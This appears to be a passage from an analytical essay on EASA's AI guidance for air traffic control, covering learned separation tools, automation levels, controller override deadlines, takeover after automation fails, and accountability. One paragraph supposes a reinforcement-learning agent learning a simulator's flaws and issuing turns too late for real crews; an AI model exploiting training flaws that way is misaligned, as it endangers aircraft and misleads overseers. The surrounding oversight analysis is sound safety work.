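- wake distance = min(D, max(T50, T10, T1))
- FTD = max(R, O, wake distance)

D is the ordinary distance minimum, and R is the minimum radar separation. O is the spacing that gives the leader time to leave the runway. T50, T10 and T1 are the distances, with buffers, that satisfy three time-based criteria. If D is 5 miles, the largest of the three T values is 4.1, R is 2.5 and O is 3, the FTD is 4.1 miles. The method can reduce the wake separation but cannot raise it above the ordinary minimum, and the FTD cannot fall below the radar minimum.

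The three criteria come from the time gaps that the ordinary distance rule produces in light wind. For each aircraft type, EUROCONTROL takes the median, 10th percentile and 1st percentile of those gaps. If followers are exactly at the FTD, no more than half of the pairs may have a gap below the median, no more than 10% below the 10th percentile and no more than 1% below the 1st, whatever the wind. EASA's summary of the safety strategy is "as safe as before". The assessment covers wake encounters, runway collisions and mid-air collisions, all of which closer spacing could make worse.

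The records contain too few examples of some aircraft and conditions to show that the learned models are safe for them. "Coverage functions" therefore use data kept out of training to compare the models' error rates with the three limits for each aircraft type, airline, runway and wind condition. Where the error rate is too high or too uncertain, the tool switches to models without machine learning, which keep the aircraft further apart.

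EASA classifies the tool as Level 1 because it does not divide tasks with the controller, communicate in both directions or form its own representation of the situation. Of the tool's two marks, EASA places the FTD at Level 1A because machine learning hardly changes the controller's work. The controller gets a target separation from the system instead of from a table, and would need the mark for any form of time-based separation. The ITD is Level 1B because it is new to controllers, who are not used to working out this distance or trained to do so, and have to rely on the tool. The highest level applies to the whole system, so the tool is Level 1B.

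EASA's test for the boundary is whether the tool helps the user choose between options, but its reasons here are mostly about how much the tool changes the work and how far the controller depends on it. Oddly, the ITD has the higher level, although the controller may space aircraft more or less widely than the ITD as long as the FTD is respected. The FTD is a limit that the controller must not go below, yet it counts only as information.

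EASA's account gives the limits that the tool must meet and examples of aircraft types and airlines that pass or fail, but not an overall success rate or the number of extra landings. The learned FTDs must agree with those of a physics-based model, but the text does not define the criterion for agreement and only notes that someone should. Each air navigation service provider must still carry out its own safety assessment and confirm the proposed software assurance level, SWAL 3. EUROCONTROL leaves the recording of data during operation to the manufacturer that builds the models into its equipment.

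Cappellazzo lists Heathrow, Gatwick and Amsterdam as using time-based separation, and Vienna, Zurich and Paris Charles de Gaulle among the airports that are interested in it or have plans for it. The presentation also describes the machine-learned version but does not name an airport that uses it. The first three airports are therefore evidence that the spacing method works in practice, but not that controllers already use the learned models. According to *AI for the Aviation Network* (Cramet, 2024), another EUROCONTROL presentation, the need to retrain the models at each airport "remains a constraint".

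### The limits of full authority

EASA's table gives the controller full authority at both Level 1A and Level 1B. This is formally true of the spacing tool, since the controller needs no approval to leave more room than the FTD requires. In Issue 01 (2021), however, EASA assigned Level 1B to the version that adds the ITD to the ordinary distance minima, but wrote that the time-based versions "could be classified up to Level 2" because the controller cannot check whether an FTD is safe. To set the minimum, these versions replace the distance rules that controllers know with a calculation that, in EASA's words, the controller "cannot override because of the lack of information".

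Issue 02 omits this argument and does not answer it. EASA had noted in 2021 that controllers could not check the FTD even when it was calculated without machine learning, because the calculation is too complex to show them. The learned models are therefore not to blame, but controllers still cannot judge the distance. A controller who distrusts the tool can only be more cautious and return to the ordinary minimum, and the airport then loses the extra landings for that pair.

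A prediction can also settle a decision without recommending anything. Suppose an airliner is climbing through flight level 280 and will cross another aircraft, level at 310, in three minutes. To be at least 1,000 feet above it, the airliner has to reach flight level 320 by then. If the tool predicts a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, the airliner will be at 325 and the controller can let it continue. At 1,200 feet per minute it will reach only 316, and the controller has to stop the climb or turn one of the aircraft. The tool shows only a number and is Level 1A, but a controller who believes it has hardly any choice left.

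The same thing can happen in flow management, which EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network would affect. A flight's predicted climb rate affects which block of airspace it is expected to be in at a given time, and so whether that block appears overloaded. If it does, people discuss rerouting or delaying flights. They have full authority over the remedy, but they may have no independent way to tell whether the overload is real.

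At Level 1B, the risk is that the controller accepts a recommendation without examining it. If a tool recommends a single turn while the controller is busy with a dozen aircraft, checking it properly means looking at the surrounding traffic and considering the alternatives, which is most of the work of solving the conflict without the tool.

Experiments with controllers suggest that the concern is justified, at least for tools that detect conflicts. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, who co-authored the model behind EASA's levels, had experienced controllers handle simulated traffic with and without a conflict-detection aid. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. But they were better at detecting a particular conflict with no aid than with an unreliable one. Such an aid would be roughly Level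 1A if it used machine learning. The controllers had the same formal authority with and without it. The experiment did not measure how often controllers accept a wrong clearance, so it is weaker evidence about Level 1B.

EASA acknowledges the problem most directly in an example from maintenance. Issue 01 warns of "complacency and over-reliance" when inspectors use a Level 1B system that looks for damage in images of aircraft parts. Inspectors who are very confident in the system may check less thoroughly when it reports no defect. EASA replies that a person still makes the final decision, and that organisations already have safety management systems to deal with human error. But the first part of that reply relies on the same check that the inspector may be neglecting.

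The spacing tool has more specific protection. EASA relies on the buffers in both marks and on alerts, such as the one for a follower catching up and the automatic display of the FTD. Cappellazzo adds alerts for speed and for aircraft in the wrong sequence. These alerts can help a controller who has misjudged the spacing or lost track of the order. They are less useful if the FTD is too short, because a controller who keeps to it would have no reason to expect a warning.

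Protection against a wrong FTD has to come from the calculation. The coverage functions exclude the learned models from cases where they have performed badly or have too little data, and the radar minimum sets a lower limit. Between that limit and the ordinary wake minimum, the controller depends on the tool. In the earlier example, that range is 2.5 to 5 miles, minus any part that the runway spacing rules out. If the tool showed an FTD of 3.5 miles where the wake required 4.1, the controller could not tell from the screen that it was wrong.

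## Level 2: systems that act while the controller can override

At Level 2, the software can act on traffic directly, for example by sending a clearance to an aircraft, while the controller can monitor and override the software. EASA divides the level into cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B), which differ in how freely the controller and the software can share the work.

### Cooperation and collaboration

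In cooperation, the system helps the controller achieve the controller's own goal, and the controller has full authority. The system's designers decide in advance which tasks it performs, and it gives the controller feedback on its decisions and actions. EASA does not expect the system and the controller to share an understanding of the situation or to communicate much beyond that feedback.

In collaboration, the controller and the system pursue a shared goal and work out solutions together. They can change strategy and reassign tasks in real time, so they need good communication and shared situation awareness. The controller has partial authority. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a lone pilot and discusses changes of plan in ordinary speech.

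In March 2024 EASA thought existing technology might be enough for Levels 1 and 2A, but that Level 2B would probably need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. Language models have since improved greatly at both. But Issue 02 leaves these models to later issues, so an applicant who built a 2B system on one would find little guidance in it on assuring the model.

The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that the controller or the system may hold. The allocation pattern is who holds which task at a given moment.

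For example, the scheme for a tool in an en-route sector might contain four tasks: transferring flights to the next sector's frequency, sending level changes by data link, checking that aircraft follow their clearances, and resolving conflicts between pairs of cruising aircraft. Emergencies and weather avoidance are outside the scheme, so the controller always handles them. The pattern of tasks assigned to the tool can change while the scheme stays the same. At five in the morning, with six aircraft in the sector, the tool may have all four tasks. At nine, with thunderstorms in the area, it may have only the transfers and the checks.

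EASA fixes the task allocation scheme at both 2A and 2B, but the allocation pattern is "predefined" at 2A and "dynamic" at 2B. A predefined pattern can presumably still vary if the designers planned the variation. The sector tool could give up two of its tasks whenever traffic passes a set number of flights and remain at 2A. The pattern becomes dynamic when the controller and the tool can agree on a division of work that nobody specified beforehand. For instance, the controller might ask the tool to take two conflicts, and the tool might propose taking a third instead.

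Under EASA's rules, either the user or the system can hold a task, but never both at once. This is easy to apply in a cockpit, where the system can manage speed while the pilot manages attitude. It is harder in a sector because every conflict involves two aircraft. If the tool is responsible for one aircraft and the controller for the other, each may leave the conflict to the other, or both may act and undo each other's solution. Designers can avoid this by assigning each conflict, rather than each aircraft, to either the tool or the controller.

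### A tool that sends what the controller accepts

The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is least clear for a tool that carries out a decision made by the controller. Suppose a conflict tool offers a turn and a climb. The controller clicks on the turn, and the tool sends the clearance to the aircraft by data link. It never sends anything without a click. Its level depends on which of EASA's conflicting statements about automatic action applies:

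| EASA's statement | Level of the tool |
|---|---|
| At Level 1, the end user implements all actions | 2A, because the tool sends the clearance |
| At Level 1B, only the end user implements the selected action | 2A, for the same reason |
| Level 1 may include automatic action, which is irrelevant to the classification | 1B, because the tool makes no decision |
| Level 2A includes automatic implementation of a decision taken by the end user | 2A |

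The third statement fits the others only if it refers to incidental actions, such as storing the controller's choice or refreshing the display. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA describes Level 2 systems as performing "automatic decisions or actions under human oversight". The word "or" implies that an automatic action is enough for Level 2. The tool is therefore best classified as 2A, and EASA's rule of assuming the higher level when in doubt gives the same result.

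A small design change could still lower the AI-based tool to level 1B, because the classification leaves out subsystems without machine learning. If the tool only drafts the message and the controller sends it from a conventional data link window, the sending no longer counts towards the level, even though the controller still reads a proposal and clicks once.

Whether a tool is classed as 1B or 2A may matter little. EASA expects 2A systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems, and it rates the change in how people interact with the system as "medium" at both 1B and 2A. A controller who accepts a bad turn without examining it creates the same problem at either level. But a tool that sends the clearance itself removes one safeguard, since a controller who has to speak the clearance has a few more seconds to notice that it is wrong.

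### A system that handles assigned flights

The boundary between 2A and 2B is harder to locate. Suppose a controller can click on any flight in the sector to assign it to the system. The system then sends the flight its turns and level changes and transfers it to the next sector. The controller handles the remaining traffic and can take a flight back with another click.

The system sends clearances without asking for approval, which EASA allows at both 2A and 2B. If it first displays each clearance for ten seconds, like the tool with the cancel button, the controller has some chance to check it, as 2A requires. If it reports a clearance only after sending it, the controller can't check it beforehand, which is closer to 2B.

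The controller assigns flights to the system, and no designer decided in advance which ones it would hold, which also points towards 2B. But the system never suggests a change to that allocation. EASA's guidance on the boundary describes a 2B system as one that can readjust the allocation of tasks, while a later objective requires only that the system can accept a change made by someone else. This system meets only the second description.

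Knowing whether the goal is shared is little help in classifying a system, because keeping aircraft apart is the goal of both the controller and any system that works alongside.

Shared situation awareness is a better test. Suppose an assigned flight will cross the path of one that the controller has kept. The controller plans to descend the second aircraft in two minutes, which would solve the problem, but has not told anyone. A 2B system would ask about the plan or propose one, then agree with the controller on which aircraft should move. A simpler system could follow a fixed rule and return any assigned flight that is due to pass within 10 miles of an unassigned one. There is a reasonable case for 2A if the system has that rule and the ten-second display, but without them the doubt rule leads to 2B.

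The simpler system may well be worse for the controller, because it handles flights while they are easy and hands them back when they become difficult. IFATCA criticises this as the "left-over strategy". The system would still have the lower AI level and fewer objectives to meet.

### The human factors objectives

Issue 02 contains 34 human factors objectives, numbered HF-01 to HF-34, in addition to those on explanations. EASA groups them as follows:

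| Objectives | Subject | Application |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 to HF-09 | Teaming and reallocation of tasks | Level 2B, although the guidance for HF-04 addresses 2A |
| HF-10 to HF-25 | Communication | Mostly conditional on the use of speech or gestures |
| HF-26 to HF-30 | Human error | Not specific to 2B; the guidance for HF-27 mentions both 2A and 2B |
| HF-31 to HF-34 | System failure | Not specific to 2B |

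**Teaming.** A 2B system has to build its own representation of the situation, reinforce the controller's awareness and support shared awareness between the two (HF-01 to HF-03). It has to propose alternatives and give reasons for them (HF-08). EASA also expects it to detect when the controller is pursuing a poor strategy (HF-05), for example because stress has made them fixate on one solution. The system should then present an alternative, show its effect on factors such as workload and distance flown, and let the controller refuse it.

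In abnormal situations, HF-06 requires the system to identify the problem and its root cause, propose a solution and explain the consequences. In one of EASA's examples, a system that gives clearances to aircraft by voice should be able to detect that the transmitter has failed and that the aircraft are not receiving its messages. The best solution may be to withdraw the system from service, in which case it has to tell the controller what will no longer be available.

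Under HF-07, the system has to detect poor decisions in time-critical situations and alert the controller. EASA suggests that it could recognise such situations from the time of day, the rate of interaction or stress in the controller's voice. This objective is hard to combine with the guidance for HF-03, under which the shared awareness should reflect the user's and the system should modify its own representation at the user's request. If the controller believes that a flight is level when it is climbing, a system that changed its representation to match would have no basis for a warning. The system needs to keep an independent record of the traffic even when it defers to the controller about what to do.

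Where procedures require a second person to check a decision, HF-04 requires the system to request that check from the user. EASA states in the guidance that a 2A system must give feedback early enough for the user to double-check or veto any decision or action, which is the most concrete protection of the controller's authority in the 34 objectives.

HF-09 covers the reallocation of tasks between the human and the system. EASA distinguishes large adjustments, such as a pilot handing over all communication for the rest of a flight, from small ones, such as a pilot asking the system for a single check while on the radio. For a controller, a large adjustment might be giving the system all frequency transfers until the end of the shift, and a small one might be asking it to check a climb while the controller is on the telephone to the next sector. The human and the system both have to stay informed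 so that they can react to a change.

**Communication.** EASA does not require a system to talk, but one that uses natural speech must acknowledge the controller's intentions, detect misunderstandings and resolve them (HF-10 to HF-13). It must not interrupt other conversations (HF-14), which is difficult because controllers spend much of their work talking on the radio. It must also make its capabilities and limits clear (HF-15), since people may expect too much of a machine that sounds human.

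The alternative is a procedural language with a small vocabulary and fixed syntax, much like the phrases controllers and pilots already use. It leaves less room for misinterpretation, but users have to remember the commands. EASA asks for a syntax that is easy to learn (HF-16) and for systems that can change from natural to procedural speech when the dialogue is going badly (HF-22 and HF-23). Neither may work in a noisy room, so the controller must be able to turn off natural speech and use another channel (HF-21), because the information still has to reach them.

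Four objectives cover gestures (HF-17 to HF-20), including one that requires the system to ignore unintentional gestures. The system should also choose its communication channel to suit the situation (HF-24 and HF-25). For instance, while a controller is listening to a pilot, the system could show a message on the screen instead of speaking.

EASA expects AI to change the errors that people make. Users may act on a wrong output without questioning it. EASA thinks this will become more likely from level 1B to 2A, and again from 2A to 2B. Users may also leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it. As approvals become more frequent, the risk of approving the wrong thing by accident will grow.

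Under HF-26, designers should minimise errors caused by the design. HF-27 extends this to errors in human-AI teamwork. EASA calls this teamwork "human-AI resource management", after the crew resource management taught to pilots. The user has to know which allocation pattern is in force and exactly which tasks it gives to whom. Where a system replaces one of two people, the revised procedures must keep cross-checking at least as effective as before. HF-28 to HF-30 require systems to tolerate errors, give users a chance to detect them and inform users when one is detected. For example, a tool could repeat the callsign and new level before sending a clearance, so that the controller notices a click on the wrong aircraft.

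When the system fails, it has to diagnose the failure, propose a solution and help the user carry it out (HF-31 to HF-33). It also has to tell users that it keeps failure logs for later analysis (HF-34). In the guidance, EASA lists backup systems, manual processes, an expected repair time and channels for support. A controller who suddenly gets 12 flights back more urgently needs to know which clearances the tool has already sent and which aircraft have not yet responded. EASA's general requirement to explain how the failure affects the service could cover this, but the guidance does not mention it.

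### How long an override remains useful

At both 2A and 2B, EASA requires that the end user can intervene in every action. The controller can cancel a clearance before the tool sends it. If the tool has sent it but the pilot has not yet acted, the controller can call the aircraft and tell the crew to disregard it. Once the aircraft is manoeuvring, the controller can undo the clearance only by issuing another, which is always possible but may come too late.

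If two aircraft fly at the same level, one north and the other east, both at 480 knots, each covers 8 nautical miles a minute. If they are due at the crossing point at the same moment, the distance between them shrinks by 8 × √2, or about 11.3 miles, every minute. They are 34 miles apart three minutes before the crossing, and they reach the 5-mile minimum 27 seconds before it.

Suppose a tool has caused this conflict by giving the eastbound flight a heading it wrongly predicted to be safe. The aircraft settles on the heading T minutes before the crossing. The controller needs 20 seconds to notice the mistake and choose a remedy. Another 20 seconds pass while the controller gives a new clearance by voice, the pilot reads it back and the aircraft begins to turn. It turns 30 degrees right at one degree a second to pass behind the northbound flight. These figures are assumptions, because EASA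 sets no reaction times for such a case.

If an aircraft could turn by an angle θ instantly, with τ minutes left, the closest distance between the two would be:

8τ × (1 + sin θ − cos θ) / √(2 + 2 sin θ)

For 30 degrees this is 2.93τ miles. The reaction takes 40 seconds, and the gradual turn acts like roughly 16 more seconds of delay. Together they take 0.94 minutes, so the closest distance is about 2.93 × (T − 0.94) miles.

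| Time left when the flight settles on the wrong heading | Distance between the aircraft at that moment | Closest distance after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 45 miles | 9.0 miles |
| 3 minutes | 34 miles | 6.0 miles |
| 2 minutes | 23 miles | 3.1 miles |
| 1.5 minutes | 17 miles | 1.6 miles |

The correction preserves 5 miles of separation only if at least 2 minutes and 40 seconds remain, at which point the aircraft are 30 miles apart. Every additional ten seconds of delay reduces separation by about half a mile. If the controller sends the correction by data link and the aircraft takes a minute to respond instead of 20 seconds, the minimum rises to about 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

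A different manoeuvre can give the controller more time. In airspace with reduced vertical minima, 1,000 feet of vertical separation is enough, and an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute covers that in 40 seconds. The descent must finish 27 seconds before the crossing. With the same 40-second reaction, it works until about 1 minute 47 seconds before the crossing, if the level below is free. The controller could also turn both aircraft or order a sharper turn. Each option has its own deadline, after which the controller can still intervene but separation will be lost.

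The estimate of 20 seconds for noticing the mistake is also optimistic, because it assumes that the controller is watching this pair. A controller who has given the pair to the tool to concentrate on something else may notice much later, perhaps only when a conflict alert sounds.

EASA's definitions set no deadline for intervention. The guidance for HF-04 comes closest by calling for timely intervention, given how much information the user receives and how critical the action is. An applicant could make this testable by calculating how late each clearance could still be corrected and comparing that with the time controllers need in simulations. The tool would send a clearance by itself only if there was enough time to correct it. Otherwise, the controller would have to confirm it first.

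This would make the override more meaningful, but the controller would have to confirm the most urgent clearances when there is least time to examine them. A delay that is harmless eight minutes before a conflict could also reduce the separation provided by the tool's solution by half a mile when only two minutes remain. In the most urgent cases, it may be safer to let the tool act at once if it has first checked that another escape, such as a free level below, will remain open should the clearance turn out to be wrong.

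If the controller turns an aircraft that the tool is still managing, the tool may detect a deviation from its plan and cause confusion by sending a new clearance to correct it. The controller's intervention should therefore also take the task away from the tool. HF-09 requires a 2B system to be capable of reallocating tasks this way, but EASA does not state that an override must trigger the reallocation.

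### Who is accountable

According to EASA, the end user may release some authority to a Level 2 system but "consistently remains accountable for the operations". EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice and expects to give it specific attention only at Level 3. In the list of questions it proposed to authorities in September 2026, EASA likewise asks who remains responsible for a decision or action "in the case of advanced automation", its term for Level 3.

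The objection is that a controller who monitors a system has to answer for decisions that he or she did not make. This objection is weakest at 2A when the controller chooses the clearance and the tool only sends it. It is stronger when a 2A system chooses the clearance and the controller has a few seconds to veto it. By definition, a controller at 2B has only partial authority but remains accountable for the whole operation.

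EASA could reply that controllers already depend on work they did not do. They trust radar positions they cannot verify, and the tactical controller acts on agreements made by the planner. Being accountable for the operation need not mean taking the blame for every fault. The service provider must still assess the safety of a new system, and the competent authority must still approve the change. If "current practice" includes these duties, EASA's statement also leaves them in place.

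This reply overlooks that a planner is a licensed controller who can explain a decision and answer for it. If a 2B system takes over the planner's tasks, there is no longer a planner to hold accountable. Even if the rules stay the same, the planner's share of responsibility then passes to the remaining controller, the provider or the manufacturer.

EASA notes that in aircraft maintenance a person must sign off work done by a Level 2 system, which may limit what such systems can do under the current rules. A mechanic can refuse to sign until the inspection is complete. Controllers have no equivalent sign-off for a clearance that a 2B system has sent, and the aircraft keeps flying while they examine it.

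In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an article about air taxis, Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that besides certifying intelligent machines, aviation must define the authority under which they operate and who is responsible when automated decisions cause harm. Air taxis without a pilot on board are closer to EASA's Level 3, but a 2B tool that turns an airliner without waiting for approval raises the same questions, and it is easy to assign responsibility to the controller who is present.

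Recorded data could at least make the assignment fairer. EASA requires systems to record what investigators need to explain their behaviour and interactions with the user. For the two crossing aircraft, the recording could show who held the conflict, when the clearance appeared on the screen and how long the controller took to react. If the wrong heading took effect two minutes before the crossing, it would show that the controller turned the aircraft within 40 seconds and still lost separation. EASA holds that controller accountable for the operation, but does not specify whether this covers the tool's choice of heading or only the controller's response.

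## Level 3: systems that decide and act with limited or no human involvement

At Level 3, the system runs the operation without needing anyone's approval. At Level 3A, a person oversees it and can override selected decisions and actions after an alert. At Level 3B, no person takes part. EASA defined both classes in Issue 02 but wrote objectives only for Levels 1 and 2, so Level 3 had no guidance for more than two years.

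### Where Level 2B ends

EASA separates 2B from 3A by how much the end user can intervene. A Level 2 user can intervene in every one of the system's decisions and actions. A 3A user can override the system only when safety requires it, though the definition of "safeguarded" also includes security. EASA's example of 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

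Levels 2B and 3A differ for the controller when there is no safety problem. Suppose the tool has turned a flight to pass behind another, but the controller would rather have it climb because the next sector's controller wants it higher. The controller can cancel the turn at 2B but not at 3A, where the turn stays in place because the two aircraft are safely apart and no alert has sounded. The practical reason for this restriction is that a tool managing every flight in a sector plans each clearance around the others, so someone who has not followed the traffic could disrupt several flights by changing one.

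The wording leaves the boundary between 2B and 3A open to dispute. A working position might have a button that lets the controller take back any flight at any moment, which suggests 2B, while the provider's manual limits its use to after an alert, which suggests 3A. If the controller is covering several sectors, 3A fits better, because they cannot maintain the shared situation awareness that 2B requires.

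It is also unclear what a 3A controller may do about a danger that the system has missed. Read strictly, "upon alerting" means the controller may act only after an alert, even if two aircraft are visibly converging. No provider could sensibly write such a procedure, so presumably the alert may come from elsewhere, such as a conventional conflict alarm or a pilot's call, but the definition does not specify a source.

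### Where Level 3A ends

In 2024 EASA distinguished 3A from 3B solely by whether an end user is present "in the loop of operations", and promised to refine the distinction. Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026, still relies on presence, describing Level 3 operations as ones in which the end user may be "either remotely present, or not present". Issue 02 had already allowed for remote presence by placing a 3A system "under remote monitoring of the end user".

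"Remotely" is less clear in air traffic control than for an aircraft with no pilot on board, because controllers always work at a distance from the aircraft. In air traffic control, it would have to mean distance from the task. A supervisor who watches a status panel for six sectors would probably count as remotely present. A controller on call at home, half an hour from the nearest working position, can answer an alert but can do nothing about a conflict four minutes away. Classifying a system that relies on that controller as 3A would imply a safeguard that it does not have, and EASA's rule of assuming the higher level in case of doubt would make it 3B.

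Pilots complicate the boundary between levels 3A and 3B. Even in a sector with no controller, they receive the tool's clearances, send it requests and can refuse an instruction they consider unsafe. Such a sector is better read as 3B, because a pilot can protect one aircraft but cannot oversee the traffic. However, Issue 02 includes flight crews as well as controllers among the people who work operationally with AI. If pilots are end users of the tool, each has a limited power to override it, which would suggest 3A. An applicant would have to decide whether to include pilots when listing the system's end users.

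### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

According to mefby's essay on the paper's foreword and introduction, EASA proposes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, which matches 3A. Under "delegated oversight", an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. Delegated oversight seems intended mainly for 3B. Both forms are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

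In a control centre, the overseer could be a separate program that compares every clearance with the radar tracks and stops the main tool when two aircraft get too close. It would react faster than a person and would not get bored. But if it used the same radar data or trajectory predictions as the main tool, both could make the same error. It is also debatable whether a program can provide human oversight when the only people involved are its designers. EASA may have some latitude, because aviation rules have to take account of the EU AI Act's requirements instead of applying them directly.

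The essay also describes a new purpose for the fourth building block, AI safety risk mitigation, which is to manage the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight.

The paper's two added techniques, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, suit systems that choose actions. A reinforcement learning agent could practise in a simulated sector, with rewards for keeping aircraft 5 miles apart and penalties for extra distance flown. It might find good solutions no engineer had thought of, but it would also learn the simulator's mistakes. If simulated pilots always responded within ten seconds, the agent could learn to issue turn instructions late, which would be dangerous with real crews, who sometimes take a minute.

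A symbolic system's knowledge base for a sector might contain the separation minima, the climb limits of each aircraft type and the agreements with neighbouring sectors. As mefby explains, such a system differs from a conventional program because its reasoning engine draws its own inferences. An inspector can read the knowledge base, but a missing or contradictory entry can still lead to a bad clearance. A developer could also combine a symbolic checker with a learned agent, so that the checker rejects any clearance from the agent that breaks a separation rule.

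EASA's rulemaking has no equivalent to these proposals yet. Ryan reports that the regulations EASA proposed in November 2025 cover only systems that assist people or work with them.

### A sector that runs itself

Suppose a 3A system separates all the traffic in a high-altitude sector. Its operational domain, the conditions it is designed for, allows up to 18 aircraft with working data links and thunderstorms on no more than one of the three main routes. Emergencies are outside the domain. One controller oversees this sector and two others.

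At two o'clock there are 12 aircraft in the sector, and a line of storms is moving towards a second route. The system predicts that it will be at the edge of its operating domain by 2:20 and alerts the controller immediately. The controller has 20 minutes, which is enough to call in a colleague, ask flow managers to hold back some flights and take over the traffic a few aircraft at a time. If the sector is 100 nautical miles wide, a flight at 480 knots crosses it in 12.5 minutes. Most of the aircraft on the screen at the time of the alert will therefore have left by 2:20, and the controller mainly needs to know about those that have yet to arrive.

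Emergencies come without such notice. If an aircraft loses cabin pressure and dives through the flight levels below it, the system leaves its domain immediately, so the alert comes at the same time as the problem.

In either case the controller has to rebuild a picture of the traffic. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, use a standard division of situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. Applied to this sector, it gives the following needs:

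| Part of the picture | What the controller must know at the alert | Where it can be found |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Position, level, speed and callsign of each aircraft | The radar screen |
| Comprehension | Clearances already sent, replies still missing, flights not yet at their cleared level, agreements with other sectors | The system's records |
| Projection | Which pairs will conflict and when, and how long the system can keep working | The system's predictions |

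The alert in the last row is the most urgent and the least dependable. The system raised it because the system was near the limit of what it can handle, where its predictions may also become unreliable.

### How long a takeover takes

Experiments in simulated air traffic control show that more automation makes people slower to step in. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 university students in a sector with a median of eight aircraft. For half of them, the software highlighted all aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the participant judged which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by raising one aircraft 1,000 feet. In both groups, the software missed six of 30 conflicts without warning. The second group took longer to resolve the missed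 conflicts.

Participants in both groups also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting more workload or fatigue than they usually did. The effect of trust was less clear. Participants caught more of the software's failures when they trusted it more than usual, but in an earlier experiment by Griffiths, increased trust slowed responses.

The software in this experiment failed without an alert, whereas a 3A system is supposed to raise one. The response times therefore include the time participants took to notice the failure. They best illustrate the risk of a 3A system that does not detect that it has left its domain.

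Kim and colleagues tested a situation closer to a 3A takeover. Eight staff and students at Delft University of Technology watched a fully automated sector with about 12 aircraft on average. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation stopped and the participant had to control everything by hand, with four conflicts still to come. Participants reported a sharp rise in workload, but none lost separation.

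That result is encouraging but is weak evidence about real sectors. All the aircraft flew at one level, and participants changed headings and speeds with a mouse instead of talking to pilots. They also knew the automation might fail. However, the simulation ran at twice normal speed, which made the task harder. The researchers measured workload, separation and the number of commands, but not how long participants needed to understand the traffic.

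The experiment also included a way to keep the supervisor mentally involved. While the automation was running, a window regularly displayed a yes-or-no question about the traffic. Questions that required comprehension and projection, such as whether one aircraft had to overtake another to avoid a conflict, reduced the jump in workload after a long quiet period. They did not clearly improve separation or reduce the number of commands. They also took up the supervisor's attention, which would be a drawback for someone covering three sectors.

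Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* reports response times of 3 to 20 seconds after a takeover request, but these figures should not be applied to air traffic control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such studies, measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which can come long before the driver understands the situation. A driver also has only one vehicle to control. Remote operators are a closer comparison because they start with no direct view of the scene. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns of a potentially hazardous delay while they work out what has gone wrong.

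In the absence of a measured figure for controllers, a rough calculation shows what is at stake. Assume that a controller needs ten seconds per aircraft to absorb its position, clearance and intentions. Assume also that one pair is on the same crossing course as in the Level 2 example, with both aircraft at 480 knots and due at the crossing point together. Once the controller understands the traffic, choosing a remedy takes 20 seconds, and another 20 pass before the aircraft responds. To preserve separation, the alert has to come at least this long before the crossing:

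| Aircraft in the sector | Time to absorb the traffic | Warning needed for a 30-degree turn | Warning needed for a 1,000-foot descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 minute | 3 min 40 s | 2 min 50 s |
| 12 | 2 minutes | 4 min 40 s | 3 min 50 s |
| 18 | 3 minutes | 5 min 40 s | 4 min 50 s |

With 12 aircraft and four minutes' warning, the turn would leave the pair only about 3 miles apart. The descent would succeed with ten seconds to spare if the level below was free. A controller could save time by dealing with the pair before looking at the rest of the traffic, but might send one of them into the path of a third aircraft. If a second conflict arose in the same few minutes, the controller would have to resolve the first before dealing with it.

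### Whether limited authority is usable

The controller's override is useful if the system can keep traffic safe for longer than the controller needs to take over. This is easily the case in the storm but not in the emergency descent, where giving the controller full authority at the moment of the alert would not help much.

A designer could reply that the system must always be able to reach a safe state without help. Automated cars work partly on this principle. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the car takes fallback action such as slowing down while it waits for the driver.

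Airliners cannot stop in midair, so the safe state for a sector has to be a traffic pattern. The system could refuse new flights and give each aircraft its own flight level. Between flight levels 290 and 410 there are 13 levels spaced 1,000 feet apart, enough for 12 aircraft. But some aircraft would be too heavy to climb to their assigned level, and others would have to pass through occupied levels on the way. Flights one minute from the sector boundary would also still enter.

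It would be safer to have the escape ready in advance. Before sending any clearance, the system could check that all the aircraft would then stay separated for ten minutes without further instructions. If it then stopped working, the controller would have ten minutes, about twice what the calculation requires for 12 aircraft. The software in the Griffiths experiment worked a little like this, since it resolved each conflict as soon as the participant accepted the second aircraft into the sector. Resolving every conflict early is less efficient, however, because many predicted conflicts disappear as winds and speeds change, and the system would move some aircraft unnecessarily.

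Even this plan fails when an aircraft abandons its clearance, as in an emergency descent. The system or a controller then has to move the traffic below within seconds. If the system's domain includes emergencies, the developer has to show that it handles them. Otherwise, a controller has to follow the traffic closely enough to act, and the operation is no longer 3A in practice.

If the system can reach a safe state unaided, the controller at 3A no longer has to rescue the traffic, only restart the service, which is more realistic for someone who has not been watching. Most of the safety difference between 3A and 3B also disappears, because the system provides the protection at both levels.

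### Who is accountable when the system has authority

Issue 02 left accountability at Level 3 to later guidance, but EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention the subject. Three months later, EASA still listed accountability among the questions for authorities to put to applicants, which suggests that it expects each applicant to propose an answer.

In mefby's summary, the human is still "predominantly responsible" at Level 2B, while at Level 3 the AI is "genuinely in charge". This describes who makes the decision but leaves open who is accountable for it, since a program cannot be disciplined or sued.

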